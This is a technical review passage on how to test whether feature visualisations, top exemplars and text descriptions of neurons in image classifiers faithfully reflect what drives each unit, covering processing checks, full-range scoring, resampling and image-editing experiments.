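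The late rise in similarity is not very reassuring, because the optimisation maximises an output unit and the activations just before the output therefore have to favour that class. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in late layers can arise by different paths.

They repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation, which compares the activation values instead of their ranks, and with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two activation vectors. The results were the same.

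After a reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed simply because they are unlike the network's training data, the researchers recalculated the two photograph baselines on two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but differs slightly, which lowers the accuracy of standard models by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that a simple shift in the data can't explain the result, unless the shift for visualisations is much larger than the one between ImageNet and NINCO.

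That exception seems quite likely to apply, since NINCO's pictures are still photographs. The control also compared the new photographs with each other, not with ImageNet photographs. A set of pencil sketches might pass the same test, because the network could process two sketches of a cat similarly to each other but differently from a photograph of a cat. So the control shows that the network processes unfamiliar photographs consistently, but it doesn't rule out that visualisations fail because they look strange. If that is the reason, more natural-looking synthesis would be a promising remedy.

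### The gap in activation

Borowski and colleagues found that synthesised images almost always activated the GoogLeNet channels used in their experiments with people about ten times as strongly as natural images did.

In a second demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues exploited this gap by adding a component to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50. The component switched on only when the unit's activation was higher than any photograph had produced. Gradient ascent reached that range, and the component then steered the synthesis for every unit towards nearly the same picture. The network's accuracy did not change.

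A large gap in activation between synthesised and natural images does not by itself show that the network processes them through different earlier units. Borowski and colleagues averaged each channel's activation map, so an image can raise the average just by repeating the same content. If the relevant texture fills a tenth of a photograph but all of a synthesised image, the synthesised image's average could be about ten times as high even if both images involve the same earlier units.

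The gap also cannot explain the low scores in the layer-by-layer check, which reflect a difference in the pattern of activations and not just in their strength. Doubling every activation in a layer would not change any of the three measures. Spearman's correlation, for example, depends only on the ranking of the activations, which would stay the same.

Closing the gap in activation between synthesised images and photographs doesn't necessarily make the synthesised images natural. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much less colour contrast, were no more similar to photographs and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Geirhos and colleagues found a narrower gap in an adversarially robust ResNet-50, where some photographs activated units slightly more strongly than the visualisations did.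 But their classifier, trained to recognise visualisations of Inception-V1, distinguished the robust network's visualisations from photographs with 99.2 per cent accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues make comparisons of readability fairer by matching activations, but neither image-quality scores nor raters' judgements can show whether the network processed the images in the usual way.

### What a low score means

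The measurements by Geirhos and colleagues support the claim that one method's visualisations of ten output units activate most of one network's layers differently from photographs of the same class. Their conclusion, that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, is broader than this evidence supports.

One possible explanation for a low score is the background. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because of the sky, which raises the same-class similarity. A visualisation that showed only the aeroplane would score lower for leaving out the sky, although images were originally synthesised to isolate the cause of a response from what accompanies it. In early layers, where large areas of smooth colour or texture can dominate the correlation, a good visualisation could therefore score low. This explanation is less convincing in the middle layers,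 where Olah and colleagues found units that respond to parts of objects, because an aeroplane without sky should still activate units for wings. Comparing the visualisations with photographs whose backgrounds had been replaced would show how much the background matters.

A less obvious problem with the different-class baseline is that photographs share features most visualisations lack, such as ordinary lighting and one main object near the middle. Layout matters because the correlation includes every position in every channel's map. In the invented layer where photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.30, "cat" visualisations might have a correlation of 0.30 with photographs of cats but only 0.10 with photographs of other things. Their score would be 0, even though the layer clearly distinguishes the cat in them. A fourth comparison, between visualisations and photographs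 of *other* classes, would reveal this. Without it, a score near 0 shows that the network processes visualisations differently from photographs of their class, but not that it detects nothing of the class in them.

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as the part of the network that leads from the input to one particular unit, but the correlation covers all the activations in a layer, including those with little or no influence on that unit. Two images could therefore activate the "cat" output through the same few hundred influential units while producing different activations in hundreds of thousands of others. To rule this out, a researcher would have to weight each earlier unit by its effect on the output, or switch units off and see which images no longer activate the output.

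Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient, because a picture can score highly and still mislead viewers. In their example, a unit responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the check, but the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Top exemplars pass by definition, because they are natural images.

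Most units that researchers want to explain are in hidden layers, where units have no corresponding class from which to take reference photographs. Researchers could use a unit's top exemplars instead, but those of a polysemantic unit may show both cats and cars, which produce dissimilar activations in earlier layers. The same-class similarity would then be low, and the rescaled score would mean very little.

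Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference in processing may explain why people predict units better from photographs than from synthesised images. This is possible, but the experiments with people used hidden channels, and people may have done better with photographs simply because the test images were also photographs.

### Later uses of the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check. Few seem to have done so. The one clear case is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts gradient ascent from a photograph instead of noise. Its objective rewards a higher activation and penalises distance from the original photograph, measured in an early layer of the network:

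$$a(x)-\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, $f$ gives the early layer's activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and altered each to raise Inception-V1's output for its class. They then computed Pearson correlations with other photographs of the class, excluding the one each altered image was made from.

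Conventional visualisations again did poorly, broadly replicating the original result on more classes. The altered photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. Moderate penalties worked best. A very strong penalty kept processing in the early layers close to natural but lowered the similarity in later ones, and with no penalty the images became more like conventional visualisations.

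A score above 1 can indicate that an image is a prototype of its class, not that it is more natural than a photograph, although *Feature Accentuation* calls these images "supernatural". Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an equally large pattern of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while a prototype with only the common pattern has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. The prototype can still be unlike typical photographs, just as the peak of a distribution can be unlike typical draws from it. Same-class similarity is therefore a useful reference point, but not the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues took it to be.

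The altered images also had an advantage in this comparison, since each began as a photograph of the right class and the penalty kept it similar to such a photograph. The result shows that gradient ascent can raise an activation without putting the network in an unusual state, but not that the changes reveal what the unit responded to in the photograph. When the researchers altered a picture of an iguana to raise the "school bus" output, the image changed substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in it. They recommend using a heatmap to hide changes in regions that didn't contribute to the original activation.

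No one seems to have applied the check to vision transformers. The closest work is *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), whose "plausibility score" measures how far visualisations are from photographs of their class in a network's intermediate layers. It uses the score to compare synthesis methods on two transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and on the convolutional ResNetV2, and acknowledges that no single measure of this kind is sufficient.

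Methods such as *VITAL* (2025) optimise images to match the statistics of real features, which is close to what the check measures, so passing it would be weaker evidence for them than for other methods.

Blending images has also provided evidence that networks process synthesised and natural images by separate routes. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes white images with a few optimised marks whose embeddings (a model's numerical summaries of images) are close to that of a target such as a real photograph, although people see no resemblance. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a photograph of the target, the similarity to the target often dropped sharply before recovering. The change would probably be smoother if the marks were a faint version of the photograph's content. However, blending two ordinary photographs can also produce a picture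 unlike either, and the blends don't show in which layers the two routes diverge.

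## Tests of exemplars across a unit's full range of responses and across datasets

Top-K exemplars are natural photographs that activate the unit, but they can still mislead a viewer because they all come from the top of the unit's response range. To find out whether an explanation holds for the rest of the range, researchers have to look at images that produce lower responses.

### A unit that responds to buses and cats

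Suppose a researcher counts a unit as active on 2,500 of 50,000 photographs. Of these 2,500, 200 show buses, 1,500 show cats and 800 show other things. Buses produce the highest activations, so the top nine exemplars all show buses. The viewer concludes that the unit is a bus detector, even though buses make up only 8 per cent of the images on which it is active.

Showing more top-ranked exemplars may not help much. If every bus ranks above every cat, even the top 200 contain no cats. Nine active images drawn at random would be far more likely to include a cat, with only about a 1 in 3,800 chance of having none. But 47 per cent of such draws would contain no buses, which drive the unit hardest, so viewers would need to see both the top nine and a random nine.

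How much the cats matter depends on what the explanation is for. If the unit's average activation is 8 for buses, 2 for cats and 1 for everything else, buses account for 30 per cent of the total activation and cats for 56 per cent. Later layers multiply activations by weights, so a strong response to a bus usually affects the output more than a weak response to a cat. Someone who cares mainly about large effects could reasonably focus more on the buses.

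In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that only the tail of the activations contains reliable signals of a concept. They study concept vectors, which are directions that researchers link to a concept they have already named. A very high activation may be good evidence that the named concept is present, even if the concept doesn't account for most of a unit's activity. In the invented example, an activation of 8 is excellent evidence of a bus, but the unit responds to seven times as many cats.

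The exemplars also depend on the dataset. If the researcher had searched only indoor photographs, there would have been no buses, and the top nine might all have shown cats, even though the unit was the same. Each set of exemplars would correctly show which images in its own dataset activate the unit most.

### Scoring a description on every image

In most work on the full range of responses, researchers grade short text descriptions, such as "bus", rather than images. They record which photographs show the described concept and measure how well this matches the unit's activations. The choice of measure strongly affects the grade. In the table, the unit is either active or inactive, and the dataset contains 250 buses and 2,000 cats in total.

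| | "Bus" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Top nine exemplars that fit | 9 | 0 |
| Recall: share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 80% | 75% |
| Precision: share of active images that show the concept | 8% | 60% |
| Accuracy: share of all images on which unit and concept agree | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The description "bus" scores slightly higher on recall, but "cat" scores clearly higher on precision and correlation. Their accuracy is almost the same because most photographs show neither animal nor vehicle and leave the unit inactive.

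*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared such measures. According to Yan and colleagues, it put most methods for describing units into a single framework, with separate parts for the unit's activations, the concept labels and the measure of similarity, and proposed two tests for comparing the measures.

A measure can be checked by deliberately damaging the labels and seeing whether the score falls. If a random half of the cats in the example lose their labels, recall stays at 75 per cent. If 2,000 random photographs without cats gain the label "cat", precision rises slightly, from 60 to 62 per cent. Accuracy falls in both cases, but only to 96.0 and 93.2 per cent. The correlation is sensitive to both kinds of damage, dropping from 0.66 to about 0.46 and 0.45. A description may be too narrow if it scores well only on recall, or too broad if it scores well only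 on precision.

### Human ratings from the whole range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used correlation to grade descriptions with human raters. Let $\bar a_i$ be the unit's activation on image $i$, after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and let $\bar c_i$ be the concept label after the same treatment. Over $n$ images, the correlation is

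$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

Computing the activations costs almost nothing, but people have to label the photographs. Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for one description of one neuron would cost about $600. Labelling a random sample is cheaper, but the sample may contain no examples of the concept. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 180 will include it only about one time in six.

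The researchers therefore chose photographs that were likely to affect the answer. Ideally, they would have sampled each image in proportion to $|\bar a_i\bar c_i|$, the size of its contribution to the sum, but this requires labels that the raters had not yet provided. They instead estimated each label roughly with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. They drew 80 per cent of the sample using these estimates and the rest uniformly, then weighted each image to correct for how likely it was to be drawn. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection and prevents any image from counting more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample.

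This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirteenth as many images. However, the gain depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. In a simulated test, sampling with SigLIP reduced the average error from 0.68 to 0.09 for concepts it detected almost perfectly, but only from 0.271 to 0.268 for concepts it detected little better than chance. The method therefore helps least with unusual concepts, where human judgement is most needed.

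The researchers estimated that their crowd workers were wrong on about 23 per cent of judgements. At that rate, most positive answers for a rare concept could be false. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show the concept, a rater would correctly identify about 8 of them and wrongly say that about 228 others show it.

To correct for this, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the raters' answers and a prior probability. Suppose the prior is 5 per cent and two of three raters say the concept is present. A majority vote would accept it, but the calculated probability is only 15 per cent. If all three say so, the probability is still only 66 per cent.

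The researchers set the prior probability that an image contains the concept either to 5 per cent for every image or to an estimate from SigLIP. With a SigLIP prior of 90 per cent, the concept has a 73 per cent probability of being present even if two of the three raters say it is absent. SigLIP's estimate can therefore outweigh the majority of raters, which may be sensible when the raters are unreliable but makes the result more dependent on SigLIP.

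The researchers tested the procedure on 10 ResNet-50 neurons with known ImageNet labels. Together, the sampling and the correction cut the cost of an evaluation by a factor of about 40.

### Which descriptions matched best

The main study compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Three raters judged each of 180 photographs for every description. Rating all 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160.

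Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one, chosen to fit the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match neurons to concepts. INVERT looks for a concept whose images tend to activate the neuron more than other images do. DnD and MAIA use language models to write descriptions. The table gives average correlations with the SigLIP prior and with the 5 per cent prior, which leaves SigLIP out of the rating correction.

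| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because it was the only method optimised for the whole range. They suggest that DnD and MAIA did worse partly because focusing on the most activating images makes their descriptions too specific. This is plausible, and the bus example shows the same mistake. But the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using the whole range.

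The study may also be biased towards Linear Explanations, because the version it tested used SigLIP to choose its concepts. SigLIP also helped to select the methods for the study, choose the photographs and, in two of the four columns, set the priors. With the 5 per cent prior, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network, though its lead over the other three methods was.

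A different test gives Linear Explanations some support without using SigLIP as the judge. For each class in another dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description best matched the class name, then measured how well that neuron's activation separated the class from others. Neurons chosen with Linear Explanations did best on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, they did about as well as those chosen with CLIP-Dissect.

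The order of the other methods is uncertain. With the SigLIP prior on ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect ranked above INVERT in the 2025 version of *Beyond Top Activations* but below it in the 2026 version. The 2025 version used half as many photographs and two raters.

All the correlations were low. The highest, 0.245, means the description accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in activation. Rating errors may explain part of this, but a single concept also seems too little to describe many neurons. Allowing Linear Explanations to combine several concepts, about five per neuron, raised its average score for ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38. SigLIP supplied the labels for that comparison, so the scores may be higher than they would be with labels from people.

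The raters judged only whether a phrase fitted a photograph and didn't have to learn anything from exemplars. The study therefore doesn't measure how well exemplars explain a neuron, and its ranking of description methods can't be used to rank image methods. A viewer might also see a pattern in nine photographs that no short phrase captures. But if the viewer reduces those photographs to "it responds to buses", that phrase has to fit the neuron's full range of responses, just as a phrase from DnD does.

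In the closest existing test of exemplars themselves, people did the forced-choice task with less extreme query images, and their accuracy fell sharply. A fuller test would show people the exemplars, ask them to predict the unit's responses to photographs that span its full range of activations, and correlate their predictions with the actual activations. The sampling method would also work here, with an image-similarity score in place of SigLIP's predictions.

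### Learning in reverse

A high score on one dataset may be partly luck, especially if the researcher tried thousands of concepts and kept the best. The same problem occurs in machine learning when a model fits its training data better than new data. Yan and colleagues used this similarity to derive their guarantees.

Yan and colleagues could adapt standard proofs about how well a model will perform on new data, because finding a concept that describes a unit is similar to training a network. In ordinary training, the labels are fixed and the researcher searches for a network that reproduces them. Here the unit is fixed instead, and the researcher searches for a concept whose labels match its activations. The list of candidate concepts replaces the set of possible networks, and the photographs used to measure the match replace the training data.

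The proof shows that the chance of a given concept's measured score being wrong by more than $r$ is at most $\delta/|C|$. The chance that this happens to any of the $|C|$ concepts is then at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the margin holds for whichever concept the researcher later chooses.

A longer list costs surprisingly little. For accuracy measured on 50,000 photographs with $\delta=0.05$, going from 1,000 to 20,000 concepts raises $r$ only from about 0.010 to 0.012. Rare concepts widen the margin for AUROC, the measure that INVERT uses, much as they do for recall. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If a share $\rho_c$ of the images show the concept, the margin is

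$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho_c(1-\rho_c)n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, this is about 0.03 for a concept that appears in one photograph in ten and 0.33 for one that appears in one in 1,000. Yan and colleagues have no such formula for correlation, but in their experiments on invented data and ImageNet photographs, the error for most measures fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes about four times as many images.

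Yan and colleagues also looked at how CLIP-Dissect's descriptions changed as the dataset grew from 100 to 50,000 photographs. Across four dataset sizes, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "signage" twice, and "merchandising" and "slogan" once each. It labelled another "python" twice, and "sculpture" and "reptiles" once each. They conclude that more photographs give more accurate descriptions, but they show only a few examples.

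The guarantee covers only images like those in the sample, so a high score can still come from a misleading correlation. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together in the dataset, "lung opacity" will score well, and, as the bound implies, it will also score well on more X-rays from the same source. Collecting more of those X-rays won't reveal the mistake, but X-rays from another hospital might.

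### Resampling the dataset

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how much a description depends on the particular images in the dataset. They draw a new dataset of the same size by picking images at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and run the description method again. After 100 rounds, they count how often each concept came first. They apply this to CLIP-Dissect and to Network Dissection, which compares a unit's activation map with regions that people have labelled.

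| | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, average share of runs won by the top concept | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection, average share of runs won by the top concept | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect, average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Network Dissection, average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

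For ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect gave its most common description in only about half of the runs, so a researcher who ran the method once would have had little reason to trust the description.

A stable description can still be wrong, since a method that always output "dog" would be perfectly stable. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but it came second to last, with a correlation of 0.034, when Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to score eight methods on the same type of network. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies adapted the method to the transformer differently.

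Yan and colleagues also keep a set of likely concepts instead of a single winner, adding concepts in order of popularity until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They claim a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right concept, provided that concept is on the list and beats every other concept by some margin $\Delta$. Their argument starts from the chance $p$ that a single run picks the wrong concept. A set covering 95 runs can miss the right concept only if at least 95 runs picked a wrong one. If the runs were independent, this would be very unlikely unless $p$ is high.

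But the runs all reuse one dataset, so they are not independent samples of the world. If that dataset favours the wrong concept, most runs will probably favour it too. The proof treats the runs as independent, and its final formula differs from the one in the theorem, so the vote shares are better seen as a useful measure of stability than as a guarantee.

The required margin can also be large. For accuracy with 1,000 concepts and 50,000 photographs, a margin of two percentage points limits $p$ to about 9 per cent. In the invented example, "cat" scores only 1.7 points higher than "bus", so the bound on $p$ is above 1 and therefore uninformative. This is another reason to avoid using accuracy for units that are rarely active.

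Researchers could apply the same resampling to exemplars with little extra computation, since they need to record the activations only once. Each photograph has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a given resample, so all nine original exemplars would appear in only about 2 per cent of resamples. With 200 buses in the dataset, however, other buses would replace any missing bus photographs. The test should therefore measure whether the content of the exemplars changes, which a person or an image-similarity model would have to judge.

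If the dataset had only three buses, about 5 per cent of resamples would contain none of them, and the researcher might notice that the unit also responds to cats. Resampling can't add a bus to a dataset that has none, so the researcher has to search a different collection of photographs or make new images to find missing content.

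## Experiments that edit images to find what drives a unit

New images can fill gaps in a dataset. Researchers can also use them to separate things that nearly always appear together in photographs, such as a bird and the branch it sits on, by changing one and leaving the other alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

The researcher starts with a hypothesis from the exemplars, for example that the unit responds to birds. The researcher then removes the bird from a photograph, keeps everything else the same and measures the activation again. Adding a bird to a photograph without one tests the hypothesis in the other direction. The editing itself can change the activation, so the researcher also needs a control edit, which changes something of about the same size that should not affect the unit.

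Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on a photograph of a bird on a branch. Removing the bird lowers it to 2, removing the branch lowers it to 7, and removing a cloud of about the same size lowers it to 7.5. The result for the cloud suggests that any edit lowers the activation by about 0.5. Subtracting this leaves a drop of 5.5 for the bird and 0.5 for the branch, so the bird matters much more in this photograph.

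Removing only one thing can still mislead, because its effect on a unit may depend on what else is in the picture. The table gives the activations of three invented units on four versions of the photograph.

| | Bird and branch | Bird only | Branch only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to birds | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only to birds on branches | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to birds or branches | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

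Removing the bird has the same effect on the first two units, so a researcher would also have to remove the branch to tell them apart. Removing the bird has no effect on the third unit, because the branch keeps that unit active. A researcher who tried only this edit would wrongly conclude that the third unit does not respond to birds.

In the occlusion experiment with human participants, the researchers removed content by covering it with a plain square. An image generator can instead fill the gap with a plausible background. But as Hesse and colleagues point out, whatever fills the gap may introduce new content, so nobody can remove something from a photograph cleanly.

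### Testing a description on generated images

Some methods generate entirely new images of the suspected content and check whether they activate the unit. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to improve descriptions of neurons step by step. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. A language model takes the list and proposes a new concept. An image generator then produces five images of the concept, and their average activation becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the description.

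For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on photographs of places, the highest-scoring starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no concept from the next seven rounds scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

The summary may have scored low because the neuron responds to two different things, pool tables and weightlifting, which no single phrase covers well. Alternatively, the generator may have drawn "table-based exercise" badly. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their search tends to follow the highest-scoring idea and can neglect other content that a polysemantic neuron responds to.

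Across six networks, an image generated from LINE's description activated the neuron more than a random photograph about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Both the search and this test used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images. When the researchers switched only the search to another generator, FLUX, the figure fell to 93 per cent. The descriptions therefore seem slightly tuned to the images produced by the generator used in the search.

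The descriptions were much worse at predicting activations on ordinary photographs. The researchers used SigLIP to estimate how well each description fitted each photograph, and these estimates had an average correlation of only 0.047 with the neuron's activation. This was the highest of the four methods they compared, but it accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to reject descriptions of neurons. The method first selects neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. For each of these neurons, it takes the 20 most activating photographs, crops them to the region that activates the neuron most and groups similar crops together. It then uses CLIP to assign two candidate concepts to each group, so one neuron can have several descriptions.

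To test a concept, they generate pictures of it and measure the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the photographs in the dataset. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98 per cent and "small round beards" only 26 per cent, although both concepts came from the photographs that most strongly activate the neuron.

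For ResNet-50, the average activation rate of six earlier description methods was between 45 and 58 per cent, so roughly half of the pictures made from their descriptions failed to activate the neuron strongly. The rate was still far above chance, since only 1 per cent of the dataset's photographs pass the threshold for strong activation. The average doesn't show how many descriptions were wrong, because it could come from a mixture of perfect and useless descriptions or from descriptions that each work half the time.

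Ji and colleagues report a rate of 86 per cent for their own method, but they calculate it after discarding every description that scored below the initial average. If four descriptions have rates of 90, 80, 30 and 20 per cent, for example, discarding the two below average raises the average from 55 to 85. Without this step, their method scored 73 per cent, still higher than the others. The first stage may also have raised the score by removing neurons that are hard to describe.

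Tests that use generated images don't isolate a cause the way an edit does. A generator trained on photographs of birds on branches may add a branch when prompted for a bird. The images generated for "bird" could then often activate the unit even if it responds only to branches.

### Removing the named object

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some of their descriptions by removing the named object from photographs that strongly activated the neuron. They did this with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a model that edits images according to written instructions. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another lowered the activations of the matching neurons almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron.

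The near-zero results are good evidence that the object mattered in those photographs. But the researchers give examples instead of an average drop, and they chose neurons that were already strongly associated with their descriptions. They also don't describe a control edit, so it is hard to tell how much of a smaller drop, like the barometer's, came from the object.

A control would be particularly useful here because the editing model sometimes changed an image's resolution. The researchers noticed that this could artificially lower activations when they edited more images. They could measure the effect by asking the model to remove something irrelevant, or to change nothing, and processing the result the same way.

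Other edits failed more obviously. Some left the object in the picture, and some changed unrelated parts of it. For one neuron, removal went largely as planned in six photographs, but its activation rose in one of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that people still need to inspect the edits, because an unexpected result could come from a wrong description or a bad edit.

### Letting the activation guide the edit

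An earlier method doesn't require the researcher to name the content in advance. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, start with a real photograph and find settings with which the generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly reproduces it. They then adjust those settings to raise or lower a neuron's activation while keeping the main object the same. To raise the activation, they maximise an objective that is roughly

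$$a(x)-w\,\|S\odot(x-x_0)\|^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mask $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to changes in the object. A similar penalty applies to the generator's compressed version of the image.

One example is a ResNet50 neuron that matters for the class "fiddler crab". An earlier study had labelled it spurious, meaning it responds to something other than the crab. Editing the photograph to raise the neuron's activation added more sand, and editing it to lower the activation removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a great deal. A neuron for "prairie chicken" behaved the same way with dry grass.

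The change in confidence is evidence that the classifier uses sand to recognise fiddler crabs, but other neurons may respond to sand too. To find out how much this neuron contributes, a researcher would have to switch it off. Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and the network lost accuracy mainly on cat classes.

The mask also makes the changes more likely to appear in the background, whatever the neuron responds to. To check the labels, Augustin and colleagues used heatmaps to measure the share of the activation on the edited images that came from outside the animal. It was 77 to 86 per cent for four neurons labelled spurious, and 31 to 50 per cent for four labelled as responding to the animal itself. They acknowledge that protecting the animal raises these shares. They protected it for both groups, so the difference between the groups is more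 informative than the shares themselves, although eight neurons is a small sample.

Augustin and colleagues also edited images of a fireboat and an alligator to raise the activation along a direction in the network's activations that contributes to the class "great white shark". Earlier work had linked this direction to a spurious feature. The edits changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then predicted a shark. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and no part of a shark had appeared. This is stronger evidence than adding more water to a picture of a shark, because the effect can't depend on a shark being in the image.

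### Adding content that suppresses a unit

Removing content from exemplars can't reveal what suppresses a unit, because the exemplars are unlikely to contain it. To test whether a spaniel's snout suppresses the "Irish setter" output, for example, the researcher has to add one.

Hesse and colleagues show that training can produce such units, using a small network that learned to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that detected red and blue pixels and a negative connection to one that detected green. The patches that activated this output most contained only red and blue pixels, although the task was to detect green, and the green pixel appeared in the patch that activated it least.

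The researchers then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. Some patches came from the images or regions that activated the channel least, and others from those that activated it most. Random patches controlled for the effect of pasting. The table gives the average activations, which are comparable only within a row. These averages can be negative because the researchers did not set negative activations to zero.

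| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average by 2.04 and random patches lowered it by 0.30, so most of the drop came from what the patches contained. The difference between the two kinds of patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16.

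High numbers are to be expected here, because most units have some negative weights and the researchers chose the patches that produced the lowest activations. The result shows that suppression is widespread, but not that each unit responds to the absence of one thing people could name. For their clearest illustrations, the researchers hand-picked three similar patches from eight, and the full sets for two channels contained several kinds of content.

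In the two convolutional networks, part of the drop may also come from only the area under the patch. The researchers averaged the activation over the whole map, so very negative values in that area would lower the average even if the response to the rest of the photograph stayed the same. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the suppression affects the network's decisions.

Hesse and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly and found the channel that contributed most to each prediction. They pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the photograph's border, which changed the prediction 84 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another dog breed can also change the prediction by adding evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original level,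 the least activating patches changed the prediction 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. Suppressing activations alone therefore changed some predictions, but far fewer than the first result suggests.

The patch test also shows that a neuron can be inactive where a concept appears without being suppressed by that concept. An earlier method compares where a neuron is active with where labelled concepts appear, then describes the neuron with a logical phrase, which can include a NOT. Hesse and colleagues pasted patches of the concepts that these phrases excluded with NOT into images. The activation fell no further than with random patches.

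Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at the least activating images and also making heatmaps for a class on images of *other* classes. A heatmap shows which pixels raise or lower an output. An "Irish setter" heatmap for a photograph of a spaniel could show that the spaniel's snout lowers the setter output, but a heatmap for a photograph of a setter cannot show this.

Hesse and colleagues tested this idea on a classifier of skin lesions. They added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch affects its "benign" output. But the network can still learn that an image without a patch is malignant, so they extended the penalty to the "malignant" output.

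They then reversed the pattern, so that only malignant images had patches. Average accuracy was 2 per cent without a penalty, 41 per cent with the usual one and 59 per cent with the extended one. The extended penalty also raised accuracy on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as a network trained without the bias. The researchers take this as a sign that they removed the bias, but patches probably still affected the network considerably, since accuracy was only 59 per cent when the pattern was reversed.

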